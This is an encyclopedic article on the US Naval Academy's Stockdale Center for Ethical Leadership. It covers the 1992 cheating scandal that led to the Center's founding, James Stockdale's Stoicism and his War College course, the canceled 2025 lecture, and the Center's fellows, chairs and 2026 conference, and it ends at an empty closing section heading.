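# The US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership: History, Mission and Work on Military Technology

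## Why the Naval Academy founded an ethics center in 1998

The United States Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, opened its ethics center in 1998, near the end of a decade of scandals, the largest of which was a case of mass cheating. It was first called the Center for the Study of Professional Military Ethics and became the Vice Admiral James B. Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership in 2006. Its staff produce teaching material on military ethics, host visiting scholars and hold a yearly conference.

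The Academy dates from 1845 and trains officers for the Navy and the Marine Corps. Its students, the midshipmen, get a free four-year education and then owe at least five years of active duty. In the *Statement of Vice Admiral Yvette M. Davids* (2025), the Academy's superintendent told a Senate subcommittee that the last four classes had supplied more than 4,000 new ensigns and second lieutenants, the lowest officer ranks of the two services. She described the Academy's mission as developing midshipmen "morally, mentally, and physically." Graduates may lead sailors or Marines very soon after leaving.

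### The 1992 cheating scandal

Midshipmen largely enforce the Academy's Honor Concept themselves. Under the Concept, which dates from 1951, student boards hear charges of lying, cheating or stealing, and the Secretary of the Navy makes the final decision on expulsions. *DOD Service Academies* (1995), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, compared three academies and found that a midshipman who knows of an honor offense and doesn't report it commits only a conduct offense, while a cadet at West Point or the Air Force Academy who does the same violates the honor code.

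The Academy's leaders relied heavily on the honor system. In May 1990, someone broke into the offices of two electrical engineering teachers. The faculty wanted to delay the final exam and write a new one, but GAO auditors reported that the superintendent gave the original exam, citing his faith in the honor system. Later analyses found no evidence of mass cheating on the exam.

Two and a half years later, an electrical engineering exam did leak. The course, Electrical Engineering 311, was required for juniors, and grades fed into the class rankings that decided who would get to fly jets. According to *5 Things to Know About the Naval Academy Cheating Scandal* (2025), a midshipman apparently obtained a master copy at least three days before the December 14, 1992, exam, and copies were sold in Bancroft Hall, the dormitory that housed the whole student body. Lewis Simms, whom the Navy later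 expelled, estimated in CBS News' *Truth And Consequences* that more than 400 of the 663 midshipmen who took the exam had seen it beforehand. This guess by one participant is about three times any official figure.

In the first round of proceedings, the Academy charged 28 midshipmen and sent 24 of them before student honor boards, which convicted 11. Academy officials then overturned five of the convictions, and by GAO's count only three midshipmen left the Academy. Those who confessed fared worst. Rodney Walker lost his place after confessing. Classmates later admitted to CBS News that, after seeing what happened to him, they lied to the board and stayed.

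The Navy's Inspector General then reopened the case and in January 1994 implicated 133 midshipmen, by the official count. Press figures were similar. Religion News Service (1997) gave 125, and Deseret News' *29 midshipmen face expulsion for cheating* put the number at 134 at one point. A special board of three admirals heard 129 cases, found 88 midshipmen guilty and expelled 26. News accounts, including one in Stars and Stripes (2021), say Navy Secretary John Dalton ordered 24 expulsions. GAO's figure of 26 is probably more reliable, because its auditors had access to Academy files.

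The lying did at least as much damage as the cheating. Cockburn (1994) reported in *US navy cheats cover up with lies* that the Inspector General found midshipmen had "repeatedly lied" to investigators and that most who confessed did so only when shown proof. Fourteen, 11 of them athletes, invoked their constitutional right to silence. Many midshipmen also thought the superintendent, Rear Admiral Thomas Lynch, had favored the football team. The Navy moved Lynch to the Pentagon and replaced him with Charles Larson, a four-star admiral, although the job normally went to a two-star admiral.

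Most of these midshipmen must have known that cheating was wrong. But they also had an unwritten code, under which "bilging" a classmate (giving his name to investigators) was the worse offense. When GAO surveyed students at the three academies in 1994, many said they would not report a friend even if they had direct knowledge of a violation. A committee led by Ambassador Richard Armitage, an Academy graduate, had found a similar problem in 1993. Its report described midshipmen who took honor seriously in their first summer and grew steadily more cynical about it over the next four years (U.S. Naval Institute, 2021). According to Midshipman Cam Eldridge, who later worked on the Academy's honor staff, the committee also found that midshipmen treated the Honor Concept as a "punitive process" and an obstacle to get around.

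The academy's problems went beyond cheating. Lynch had arrived in 1991 to reform it after male midshipmen handcuffed a female sophomore to a urinal and jeered at her. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Think Tank to Develop Military Ethics Training* also listed allegations of sexual harassment and charges of auto theft, breaking and entering and child molestation. The wider Navy was still trying to repair its reputation after Tailhook, the 1991 convention at which naval aviators assaulted women. Congress had been uneasy about the academies' ethics teaching even before the exam was stolen. The main figures whom juries convicted in the Iran-Contra affair, the secret arms deals of the Reagan years, were all academy graduates, and a Senate committee had asked the Pentagon what the academies taught about illegal orders and the misuse of power.

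### A character program, a course and a chair

The Academy first responded in 1994 by creating a character development program under an officer who reported directly to the superintendent. GAO found the earlier honor training "largely repetitive from year to year." The new plan called for 12 hours of instruction a year. The Academy also reworded its Honor Concept, which had banned lying, cheating and stealing, to say that midshipmen "stand for that which is right."

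Punishment for honor offenses became milder after the reforms. Midshipmen Ostwind and Dunlap recall in *The Honor Concept of the U.S. Naval Academy* that an offense used to mean nearly automatic expulsion. Under the new system, the Academy often kept offenders and assigned each a mentor, usually a senior officer, to meet with every week. Ostwind and Dunlap concede that this weakened the deterrent, but they think it saved good people who had made one bad decision.

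The Academy next required second-year students to take a course on moral reasoning. On Mondays a philosopher lectured on theory, and on Wednesdays and Fridays senior officers led small groups through cases from recent history, including Iran-Contra and the Academy's own cheating scandal. Religion News Service counted 32 military instructors in 1997. West Point and the Air Force Academy teach their versions to seniors, but the Naval Academy wanted midshipmen to study the material before the start of junior year, when they commit themselves to serve.

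The course still exists, under the title Ethics and Moral Reasoning for the Naval Leader. The outline in the U.S. Naval Academy's *Core Ethics Home* runs from moral perception (noticing that a situation raises a moral question) through deliberation and character to just war theory, which has two parts. *Jus ad bellum*, or justice of war, concerns a state's decision to fight, including whether the cause is just and whether peaceful means have run out. *Jus in bello*, or justice in war, concerns how its forces fight. Soldiers may not aim at civilians, and the civilian harm they foresee must not be excessive relative to the military gain. Junior officers have almost no say in whether the country goes to war, but they may face questions of conduct in war within a few years.

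Midshipmen also learn the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas and which the second half of the course relies on heavily. It distinguishes harm that a person intends from harm that he only foresees. Under the doctrine, a pilot who bombs an arms depot knowing that some people nearby will die may be acting permissibly if the gain is important enough, but it is impermissible to bomb the same people in order to frighten their government, even if the death toll is identical. The course applies this reasoning to the estimates of civilian deaths that planners make before an air strike.

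In 1997 the Academy went outside the Navy for the Monday lectures, appointing Nancy Sherman, a Georgetown University philosopher who specialized in Aristotle and Kant, as the first holder of its Distinguished Chair in Ethics. William Brehm and Ernst Volgenau, two executives of the technology company SRA International, had endowed the chair with $1.5 million. Brehm wanted it "to plug a gap" that he thought families and schools had left. Sherman wanted good character as well as good conduct, and in Aristotle's sense good character means reliably wanting to do the right thing. She also advised Larson, and the Wilson Center's *Nancy Sherman* credits her with helping to design the course and lay the groundwork for the Center.

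### The Center opens

Dalton established the Center in 1998 with money from private donors. He presented it as part of an effort to "restore and enhance the reputation of our sailors and Marines." This concern with the Navy's public image came after the Academy had been getting bad press since 1992. The plan was for the Center to hold conferences and collect case studies of ethical dilemmas for training programs throughout the armed forces.

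In its strategic plan for 2000–2005 the Academy described a broader purpose. The U.S. Naval Academy's *Strategic Initiative* gave the Center the task of improving the "ethical development of current and future leaders," beginning with midshipmen and extending to the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Defense Department "and beyond." The list of programs was long for a new office:

- case studies and other curriculum materials, including the casebook *Ethics for the Junior Officer*
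- seminars, conferences, a lecture series and workshops for faculty
- an essay prize, a film series called "Ethics at the Movies" and an annual ethics dinner
- resident fellows and sponsored research

Most of the dozen items in the early plan supported teaching, and one was research. Years later, a leader of the Center said in an interview for the U.S. Naval Academy Alumni Association's *New Era at the Stockdale Center* that research on moral development had been at the heart of its work from the beginning, which the plan only partly supports. The Academy expected the Center to enrich intellectual life on campus, improve ethics teaching across the military, and build ties to government, universities and business. It did not include among these benefits a fall in cheating or misconduct, or any other result that an outsider could have checked.

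The founding director, Albert Pierce, was a political scientist with a career in defense policy. The U.S. Naval Academy's *Dr. Albert C. Pierce* records that he wrote speeches and congressional testimony for Defense Secretary Harold Brown, covered defense for NBC News, and taught military strategy at the National War College from 1985. He ran the Center from August 1998 to February 2006, dates that the Berkley Center's *Albert C. Pierce* confirms. In those years the Center set up the programs it still runs, including its fellowships and an endowed annual conference. Pierce then founded a similar institute at the National Defense University in Washington, which suggests that the Pentagon thought the model worth copying.

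### Can officers learn ethics in a classroom?

Many naval officers doubted that any of this would help. In 1997 an essayist for the U.S. Naval Institute, who welcomed Sherman's chair, noted "predictable grumbling from traditionalists" who valued only "deck-plate" ethics teaching, the kind sailors get from their superiors aboard ship. The best-known complaint came from General Charles Krulak, the commandant of the Marine Corps and an Academy graduate. *Ethics at the Naval Academy* (Atkinson, 2001), written by an opponent of the program, quotes him telling alumni in April 1999 that midshipmen were getting "mumbo jumbo about Freud, Kant, and utilitarianism" and too little straight talk, accountability and example.

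The insult contains a real argument. The cheaters of 1992 knew the rule, broke it, and then lied out of fear or loyalty. They did not lack knowledge, which is what lectures on Kant provide. Even a satisfied student's comment could support Krulak's view. John Currie, who took Sherman's course in 1997, told Religion News Service that he had always understood the ideas in it, but "now I know what to call it."

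Captain Clemente, who chaired the department that taught the course, replied in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. He mainly argued that experience is not enough, because officers will meet situations that no rule covers or in which two duties conflict, and practice without theory is then "at best, risky." Because officers hold the power to take life, he did not think they could rely on whatever their families had taught them. He also denied that the course was soft or relativist, writing that absolutes exist and that the Academy demands compliance where the right answer is known. This is a good defense of teaching ethics to officers, but Clemente changed the goal, without acknowledging it, from stopping cheating to preparing honest people for hard choices. On results, he wrote only that the quality of the graduates "speaks for itself."

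Bill Bray, a retired Navy captain who teaches the case sessions, accepts the change of goal in *What I Have Learned Teaching Ethics to Midshipmen*. He calls it an incongruity that a course created in response to a cheating scandal is not designed to prevent cheating, and writes that midshipmen "should already know not to do this."

Bray was trying to explain a recent case. In December 2020, 653 midshipmen took a physics final online, and many consulted forbidden websites. The Academy expelled 18 and sanctioned 82 more, according to the Associated Press' *Naval Academy expels 18 after online exam cheating probe*. Bray writes that about half of the midshipmen implicated were taking the ethics course at the time, and the other half took it the following spring. If the whole class was split about evenly between the two semesters, that is roughly what one would expect if the course had no effect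 on cheating. The U.S. Naval Academy's *USNA COMPLETES PHYSICS EXAM INVESTIGATION, 18 MIDSHIPMEN SEPARATED* (2021) called for "an increased focus on character and integrity," much as the Academy had in 1994.

There is little research on the Academy's teaching, and most of it comes from master's theses. Ryan (1999) found in *An inductive study of the development, application, and sociological impact of ethics instruction* that heavy workloads and loyalty to classmates made midshipmen more willing to commit or overlook violations, and that both interfered with what the ethics program taught. He urged the academies to track the effects of their teaching over time.

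Five years later, Clark (2004) ran six focus groups with 45 seniors for *Moral development at the United States Naval Academy*. The seniors said that good personal examples and open discussion of ethical cases had improved them morally. They rated parts of the core ethics course as neutral, complained of too many repetitive character programs, and said that some officers' bad examples had done harm. Although this evidence is limited to 45 people's impressions of their own improvement, it supports Krulak's view of example and the course designers' use of case sessions. Pierce was one of Clark's advisers, which makes the lukewarm assessment of the programs more credible.

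Beyer (2007), in *An exploratory assessment of the United States Naval Academy ethical decision making instrument*, used a survey of moral reasoning and found a significant change across the year groups, mainly after the first year. Midshipmen take the ethics course in their second year, so the result is consistent with the course having worked, but equally consistent with midshipmen maturing as they get older. A survey of reasoning also can't show how midshipmen would act if a classmate offered them a stolen exam.

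Bray thinks attempts in the wider research to show an effect from ethics teaching "have not been encouraging," though some recent studies are more positive. He would rather judge the course by how graduates since the late 1990s have behaved in the gray areas of military operations, especially combat. Nobody has studied this, and he doubts that anyone could soon.

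## What Stockdale taught and how his name changed the mission

The Center took James Stockdale's name in February 2006, seven months after he died. Stockdale, a fighter pilot from the Academy's class of 1947, led American prisoners in Hanoi during the Vietnam War and said that the Stoic philosopher Epictetus had prepared him for it. He later taught a moral philosophy course for officers that was still running in 2017.

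### Epictetus in Hanoi

The Navy sent Stockdale to Stanford in 1960 for a master's degree in international relations. In *Courage under Fire*, a 1993 speech in London, he recalled that the subject bored him until he wandered into the philosophy department and met Philip Rhinelander, a professor who had served in the Navy. Rhinelander tutored him for an hour a week. At their last session, Rhinelander gave him the *Enchiridion*, or handbook, of Epictetus, who had been a slave in Nero's Rome before becoming a teacher.

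In the speech this is a turning point, but *Foundations of Moral Obligation* (Gibbons, 2017) quotes a letter in which Stockdale remembered a cooler first reaction. As a "martini drinker" and a technologist, he could see nothing in "this ancient rag" that applied to his career, and he decided that Rhinelander was "too far gone." He read the book anyway, and kept Epictetus by his bed on three cruises to the waters off Vietnam.

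Epictetus taught that a person's opinions, aims, aversions and judgments are up to him, but his body, property, health, reputation and rank are not, because other people or bad luck can take them away. Anyone who sets his heart on rank or reputation becomes the slave of whoever can grant it, and good and evil lie only in how a person uses his will. Stockdale knew this sounds odd, since nobody can be indifferent to being sent to prison. He answered with Epictetus's comparison to a ball game, in which the players try as hard as they can to get the ball across the line, though nobody wants the ball after the game. Health and rank are like the ball. Stoic indifference to them doesn't excuse a man from playing hard, because how he plays is up to him.

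On September 9, 1965, anti-aircraft fire hit Stockdale's plane over North Vietnam. As he ejected, he whispered that he was "leaving the world of technology and entering the world of Epictetus." A crowd beat him and left him with a badly broken leg. He secretly took command of about fifty American prisoners, a group that grew to more than four hundred. His captivity lasted until February 12, 1973, according to the Naval War College Archives' *James B. Stockdale papers*, and he spent four years of it in solitary confinement.

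Guards put each new prisoner through what the Americans called "the ropes." They bound his arms tightly enough to stop the circulation and bent him forward until he answered questions or recorded a confession. He then spent about a month in isolation. Men came out of isolation telling the prisoner in the next cell that they were traitors. Stockdale had given in too, and he came to think the shame hurt more than his broken bones. His interrogators also used shame against prisoners, and he believed they had little power over a man who refused to feel it.

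Torture with the ropes is a problem for Epictetus's division between what we control and what we don't, because a man who confesses within minutes seems not to control even his own speech. Stockdale had no theoretical answer, but his orders to his men dealt with the problem in practice. He dropped the official rule of giving only name, rank, serial number and date of birth, because prisoners could not keep to it under torture. Instead, he told them to refuse a short list of acts until the guards used the ropes again, so a man could obey the order and still break. He called the list BACK US. The first four letters stood for bowing in public, going on the air, admitting crimes and kissing the captors goodbye, and "US" stood for "Unity over Self." He also forbade anyone to accept early release.

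Stockdale expected prisoners to be loyal to a common standard, and he did not think loyalty required silence about those who abandoned it. After the war he tried to bring charges against the few who had collaborated, but the government refused to let the cases go forward. "Unity over Self" might also describe the midshipmen of 1992, but they lied to protect one another, which loyalty as Stockdale understood it did not require.

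It is hard to know how much of this to credit to philosophy. The subtitle of Stockdale's speech calls Hanoi a "laboratory of human behavior," but he was the only prisoner whose reading we know much about, and most of the men he considered honorable prisoners had presumably never read Epictetus. He also gave other explanations. The Stockdale Center's biography, *Vice Admiral James B. Stockdale*, records that when someone asked what had been essential to his survival, he named acting in his mother's plays, playing football and a promise to his father.

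### The War College course

In October 1977 Stockdale became president of the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, which teaches mid-career officers. He found that its curriculum included nothing that had helped him in prison. He wrote to Joseph Brennan, a philosopher from Barnard College, that he wanted students to have more than "a few mutually contradictory slogans when their backs are against the wall." He told a reporter that the ranks were full of officers raised on fads from "the better business schools." The two men designed an elective. Stockdale disliked the word "ethics," which he thought a boom in ethics courses had debased, so they called it Foundations of Moral Obligation.

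The course ran for ten weeks, with lectures on Wednesdays and a seminar on Thursdays. It began with the prisoner of war and Epictetus, continued with the Book of Job, Socrates, Aristotle, Kant, Mill, Sartre and Camus, included a week on Lenin and Soviet philosophy, and returned to the Stoics at the end. Students read the original works and novels because Stockdale wanted them to study "models of human beings under pressure." He let the military applications come up in discussion.

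His reasons came from his time in prison. He thought that people can believe for years that they control their position in life, and that only pressure shows them how little of it they control. He thought pressure also makes good and evil real to people who had treated them as "abstractions you kick around and give lectures about." He quoted Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet novelist, who blessed prison for teaching him this. But a man under torture has no time to work out a philosophy. *Enchiridion* means "ready at hand," and Stockdale said he had unknowingly stored up its lessons in the three years before he needed them. So he wanted officers to do the reading early. The argument is reasonable, although it rests on Stockdale's own memory of what worked for him.

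Students rated the course between 6.19 and 6.58 out of 7 in its first year, when it came second among 18 electives. Stockdale taught it only that year, but Brennan continued teaching it until 1992. After a two-year gap, a Coast Guard captain, Paul Regan, revived it. Regan noticed that students no longer connected the course with its founder, so he had "The Stockdale Course" added to the title, and he recalled that enrollment "immediately jumped up."

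Gibbons, who taught the course from 2009, cites student ratings and grateful letters as evidence of its value, but these measure satisfaction, not conduct. His fellow teacher Martin Cook thought the course was popular because the students had a couple of decades of adult life behind them. Cook cited Aristotle's view that ethics is of little use to the young, who lack experience. Stockdale himself took up philosophy at 38. If Cook is right, the Naval Academy has a harder job, because it teaches ethics to second-year undergraduates.

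### Nancy Sherman's doubts about the Stoic warrior

Even so, when Sherman's Academy course reached Epictetus, many midshipmen "felt they had come home," she writes in *Educating the Stoic Warrior*. Sherman, who had studied Stoicism as a scholar, admired much of what she saw of it in officers. But she thought the popular version, which she called a philosophy of "sucking it up," required too much detachment.

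Sherman reads Epictetus on the emotions more cautiously than Stockdale did. Stockdale understood Epictetus to mean that each person is totally responsible for starting and stopping his own fear, and on the way to interrogations he whispered "control fear, control guilt." Sherman agrees that emotions are in our power, but only indirectly. She thinks we can shape them by working on the opinions behind them, but can't produce them instantly at will.

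Sherman's main worry is grief. A Navy flier told her that he repeated the word "compartmentalize" before each mission. She accepts that combat may require this, but thinks a warrior also has to know when to stop. She draws on Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, many of whom told him they had died in Vietnam. Shay thought soldiers needed to mourn their dead together, as the Greeks do in the *Iliad*. A strict Stoic would reply that a friend's death lies outside our control and so is no real loss, and that we'd do better to change our attachments. Sherman prefers Aristotle, who held that friends are part of a good life and that losing one takes away part of our happiness. Her evidence is clinical experience and conversations with officers, so it can't show how often detachment does harm, but it makes the strict doctrine look risky as advice to young officers.

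Sherman also thinks readers who take only self-sufficiency from the Stoics miss half of the philosophy. Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic, compared a man who cuts himself off from others to a severed hand. She used the idea with a midshipman who had sworn his oath to the US Constitution and so doubted that he had to obey foreign commanders in a coalition.

Stockdale's conduct in prison was closer to Sherman's view than his strictest statements were. When a new prisoner confessed in a whisper to the man in the next cell that he was a traitor, the neighbor told him that they had all done the same and asked his name. Stockdale said this was a turning point for most newcomers. It was also help from other people, which Epictetus would have counted among the things not up to us. The Center has given Sherman a chance to present her doubts. In 2021 she gave midshipmen a lecture titled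 "Five Myths about Stoicism," according to the Stockdale Center's *Dr. Nancy Sherman* (2021).

### What the new name changed

The renaming changed little at first. The Center already had fellows, lectures and an annual conference, which Cindy McCain had endowed in 2001, according to the Stockdale Center's *McCain Conference*. In its 2011–12 catalog, the U.S. Naval Academy still described the director as the superintendent's adviser on "the ethical development of current and future military leaders," nearly the same wording as in its plan for 2000–2005.

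The 2006 name replaced "Study" with "Leadership," and the Center's programs also shifted toward leadership over the next decade under Colonel Art Athens, a Marine reservist from the Academy's class of 1978. The name changed before Athens took charge. He became interim director in July 2007 and director on February 4, 2008, according to the U.S. Naval Academy's *Colonel Athens*. Albert Pierce, the founding director, had left in February 2006, and it is unclear who ran the Center in the seventeen months between them.

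The U.S. Naval Academy Alumni Association, in a profile of Athens's successor, credits Athens with turning "an ethics center" into "an ethical leadership center." He added films, decision-making simulations and leadership trips to Gettysburg, and more than tripled the annual operating budget, mostly with donors' money. He left at the end of 2018.

Joseph Thomas, the director since then, is a retired Marine lieutenant colonel who enlisted out of high school and later earned a doctorate in leadership. He had been Athens's deputy for 18 months. He described the Center's vision as "preparing future Jim Stockdales" and was proud that the Center fit well with the Academy, unlike centers at some universities that set their own direction.

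The Stockdale Center's mission is now "to empower leaders to make courageous ethical decisions." The word "courageous" seems to owe something to Stockdale. It also partly addresses General Krulak's old complaint about lectures on Kant, since courage depends more on will than on theory. The Center's broader vision is to be a "beacon to the nation," bringing the Academy's lessons to influential leaders. The first plan, which predates the Stockdale name, already extended beyond the Navy. Thomas said in 2019 that the Center advised the FBI and a state fire academy, and that he had taught in Tunisia and Madagascar.

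Research is still the first of the five functions the Stockdale Center lists, but it does not appear in any of the seven aims in its *Strategic Imperatives*. Those aims cover support for the Academy, partnerships, teaching technology, dialogue with allies, money, publicity and recruitment.

### Influence the Influencer

The clearest result of the turn to leadership is a program for the people who train midshipmen. It began after a coach, a professor and a company officer each asked Athens for help with their own leadership within a few months. In the USNA Class of 1978's *A New Dimension in Leader Development*, Athens said the Center was doing a lot for midshipmen, but he wondered what it was doing for the people who influenced them most. He started with a luncheon and seminars. Donors Timothy and Susanne Sullivan then paid for a full-time director, and Alan Baker, a former chaplain of the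 Marine Corps, took the job in 2016.

Baker surveyed more than 300 staff, faculty and coaches. He sent some of them to courses at the Center for Creative Leadership and Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, took others on a wilderness expedition, and trained as a "strengths coach" with Gallup, the polling company. The idea behind the program is sound, because the seniors in Clark's 2004 focus groups had said that some officers' bad examples harmed them. But Baker called the program "invitational, not compulsory," so the officers who set those examples did not have to take part.

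Stockdale might have had mixed feelings. He wanted instincts and character to count for more than procedure, and a program about personal example can encourage that. But he had designed his own course as a defense against business-school thinking, and the center named after him was now sending people to business school.

Celeste Raver became director of influencer development in January 2022, according to the Stockdale Center's *Staff Members*. A later staff roster, from the time of the 2024–25 fellows, includes neither her nor that post. It has Thomas as director, Captain Tasya Lacy as senior associate director, Edward Barrett in charge of strategy and research, and Jen Lara as director of coaching and mentoring. The deputy's post, which Athens had created to give the Center continuity, was vacant. In early 2026 the Academy was advertising for a deputy, on a renewable term of about three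 years that depends on gifts. The duties listed in the U.S. Naval Academy's *Deputy Director, Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership* include keeping the Center "aligned with the Commandant's priorities"; the Commandant oversees midshipmen's military training.

### The canceled lecture of April 2025

The Center's place inside a military hierarchy became a public issue in 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the Center coordinates the Stutt lecture each spring, which brings a distinguished speaker to midshipmen in the core ethics course. Ryan Holiday, who writes popular books on Stoicism, was due to speak that year. Bertrand reported for CNN, in *US Naval Academy canceled author's lecture that would have criticized book bans*, that the Academy had invited Holiday in November 2024 to speak about wisdom on April 14, 2025. He had lectured there more than half a dozen times since 2019.

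Earlier that April, the Academy had removed 381 books from its library, including Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings*, to comply with the Trump administration's orders against diversity programs. Holiday's slides included a news article about the removal and a photograph of his bookstore, which displayed on its front a song lyric about removing books. He submitted the slides the night before the talk, and senior Academy leaders reviewed them. About an hour before the talk, someone called to ask whether he would leave the books out of it. He said no, and the Academy canceled the lecture.

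A Navy spokesman called the cancellation "a schedule change" and said that the Academy is "an apolitical institution." According to ABC News' *Naval Academy cancels speech by podcaster amid cultural turmoil* (2025), the Navy wanted to avoid what it saw as political content. Holiday gives a different reason in *This Is How Smart People Get Smart (And Fools Get More Foolish)*, writing that his hosts told him they were "extremely worried about reprisals" from the Secretary of Defense.

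The Academy had a case, because midshipmen will have to serve under presidents of both parties and a guest speaker was about to criticize a current policy in a lecture for their ethics course. Holiday told CNN that he too wanted the Academy to be apolitical, and that this was why he objected to political meddling with its library. He also pointed out that nobody had minded when his talk the year before was about Jimmy Carter, another Academy graduate.

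Most of Holiday's canceled talk was about Stockdale, and the example was a strong one. Stockdale had spent a year at Stanford reading Marx and Lenin at the Navy's expense, with no critics of Marxism on the reading list, and he later drew on that reading to tell an interrogator in Hanoi that the man had misunderstood Lenin. He then assigned Lenin to American officers during the Cold War. Holiday's other comparison is weaker. He likened the phone call to the "extortion environments" that Stockdale described in prison, though he admitted that he had less at stake and that nobody had threatened him. The officers who called him were under more pressure, since they answered to the Secretary and he did not.

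Holiday said his slides had gone up the chain of command, so the decision probably came from above the Center. He flew home, wrote about the episode for The New York Times and recorded the lecture in his studio in Texas.

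## How chairs, fellows and a yearly conference produce the research

Each academic year, the Center's staff choose a research topic, bring three or four resident fellows to Annapolis to work on it, and hold the McCain Conference on the same topic in the spring. They send the conference's recommendations to the Secretary of the Navy, the Chief of Naval Operations and the Commandant of the Marine Corps.

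### The fellows and their seminar

The Center advertises the fellowship widely. Applications go to its dean of research and its director of research and scholarship in ethics, according to the Center's *Fellowship Program*. The Center has elsewhere given both titles to Edward Barrett, so he probably has the largest say in choosing fellows. Barrett was a fellow in 2007–08 and is now the Volgenau Director of Strategy and Research. He works with the fellows on each year's topic, and he took part in at least five panels of the 2021 conference, which the Center held online.

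The fellows meet in a weekly seminar for two semesters with Center staff, Academy professors and some advanced midshipmen. They hear guest speakers, travel to consult other experts, and write papers alone or jointly. They also teach midshipmen in core and elective courses and turn their research into case studies for the classroom. The U.S. Naval Academy Alumni Association and Foundation's *Campaign Report* credits the research program with more than 160 publications and puts the number of fellows during its fundraising campaign at 27. That would be about six publications per fellow, though staff and professors may have written some of them.

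The Center says the fellowship brings together civilian academics and military professionals. This was accurate at first. Of the 15 fellows it lists for 2006 to 2010, six have a military rank by their names. None of the later fellows do, although some may have served. In 2023–24, when the topic was liberal democracy, the fellows were William Galston of the Brookings Institution, Graeme Wood of The Atlantic, and two scholars of political philosophy, according to the Center's *2023-2024 Impact Report*. Military experience now has to come mostly from the staff and the midshipmen in the seminar.

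The fellowship year can be a first step in a younger scholar's career. The Center lists nine fellows with new doctorates who went on to jobs at places such as Colgate University and the Naval Postgraduate School. One, Michael Robillard, has since returned to the Center's staff to teach ethics.

The fellows for 2025–26, when the topic was the military profession, were Isabel Canfield, Reuben Sass and Alex Macartney. A Stockdale Center staff roster lists the same three under 2024–25, apparently by mistake, and adds a fourth, Elisabeth Paris. The Center doesn't give the fields of past fellows, but it does for the 2026–27 group: a philosopher who studies vice and moral failure and three scholars of politics, one of them from the Academy's faculty.

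### The conference of April 2026

The Center scheduled the 2026 conference, "The Military Profession in the Era of Great Power Conflict," for April 16 and 17. It called this the 25th annual conference, as it had the 2025 one. The 2026 conference is probably the 25th, because the 2018 conference was the 18th and the Stockdale Center's *McCain Conference Video* skips from 2019 to 2021, which suggests that there was no conference in 2020.

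General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking officer, was due to give the opening keynote, but no public source confirms that he did. The Stockdale Center's *McCain Conference Information* lists his talk in Annapolis at 8:45 a.m. on April 16. The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth and Caine give update from Pentagon as US blockades Iran* (2026) announced that he and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, would brief reporters at the Pentagon at 8 a.m. that day. Caine attended the briefing. A photograph in the Department of War's *Hegseth Urges Iran to 'Choose Wisely' During Epic Fury Ceasefire, Blockade* (2026) shows him at a lectern, and Hegseth refers to him in the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Caine could hardly have kept to the printed schedule, though he may have reached Annapolis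 late or spoken by video.

The rest of the program included philosophers, lawyers and officers. Charles Pede, a retired general who teaches law, had an hour on the "LSCO lawyer" debate, which is about whether legal habits formed in counterinsurgency would suit large-scale combat operations (LSCO) between major powers. Michael Walzer, the best-known living just war theorist, shared a panel on supreme emergency and conscription with the philosopher Kit Wellman. Supreme emergency is Walzer's term for a danger so grave and close that a state may override the ban on attacking civilians. Other panels covered nuclear deterrence, territorial rights, proxy wars and how to end a war, and one covered AI and "supersoldiers."

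None of the 2025–26 fellows is listed as a speaker at the 2026 conference, although the Center describes the conference as the place where fellows and outsiders debate the year's research. The only resident fellows on the program were two from earlier years, Jovana Davidovic and David Lefkowitz. In 2024, at least three of the four fellows sat on panels. The 2025–26 fellows may well have joined the discussion from the audience, and the seminar may have influenced the choice of speakers, but the program looks more like a gathering of established experts than a report on the fellows' findings.

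The Stockdale Center (2018) reported in its newsletter that at the 2018 conference, on conflict within states, Wellman found most of Lincoln's arguments against secession unconvincing. He held that the aim of ending slavery did not justify the Civil War's bloodshed if the South could have been induced to give up slavery some other way. Members of the audience challenged that condition. His argument depends heavily on it, because if no inducement would have worked, the alternative to the war was more slavery.

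Maria Stephan of the U.S. Institute of Peace then presented a study of 330 resistance campaigns, in which 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 25 percent of the violent ones. The result is uncomfortable for future officers, but some of the gap may exist because movements turn to violence mainly where peaceful protest has little chance.

### Has any of it changed policy?

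The Secretary, the Chief of Naval Operations and the Commandant received an executive summary of the 2018 conference. The Stockdale Center's *Research Programs and Resources* claims that fellows' research has "a significant impact" on national policy making, but it doesn't name a policy. There is no public evidence that any recommendation from the conference has changed national policy.

The summaries may still have had an effect, because an admiral who reads one and later decides differently leaves no record of why. But after a quarter of a century of conferences, one would expect the Center to have an example to show its donors.

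The Stockdale Center led an international team that spent three years writing a leadership and ethics curriculum for NATO forces. Courses at the Academy use case studies by the center's fellows.

### The two chairs

The Center also has two senior posts for people with established reputations. At least three scholars have held the Distinguished Chair in Ethics since Nancy Sherman, but only some of their dates are clear.

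- George Lucas, a philosopher who has written on cyber warfare and on anthropologists working for armies, holds the title of emeritus, according to PRIO's *George Lucas*. The Center already described him as an emeritus professor at its 2021 conference, so his term had presumably ended by then.
- David Luban, a just war theorist, held the chair in 2023–24. The U.S. Naval Academy's *2025 Impact Underway Report* (2025) includes him among departing staff.
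- Mitt Regan, a lawyer who has worked with Ukraine's prosecutor general on war crimes, is a former holder and still a senior research fellow. He most likely served before Luban.

The roster that describes Regan as a former holder does not include a current one.

The Center has called Luban's post the Class of 1965 chair and Regan's the Class of 1984 chair. These are probably two names for one post, since the full staff list for 2023–24 has a single ethics chair and no source shows two people holding ethics chairs at the same time. The name may have changed with the sponsor, or one of the class years may be a mistake. It is possible, but less likely, that there was a second chair and it was empty in 2023–24. Neither name includes William Brehm or Ernst Volgenau, who endowed the original chair.

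The Distinguished Chair of Leadership is a separate post, and its two most recent holders are retired senior officers. John Wissler, a Marine lieutenant general, held it in 2023–24 and had left by 2025. The current holder is Bill Byrne, who commanded the Nimitz carrier strike group and later helped run the staff that serves the Joint Chiefs. According to the Stockdale Center's *Rear Admiral (retired) Bill Byrne*, he also heads a firm that advises clients on team-building and strategy. Between the two posts, midshipmen can learn from a former commander as well as a philosopher or lawyer who questions the profession.

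### Who pays

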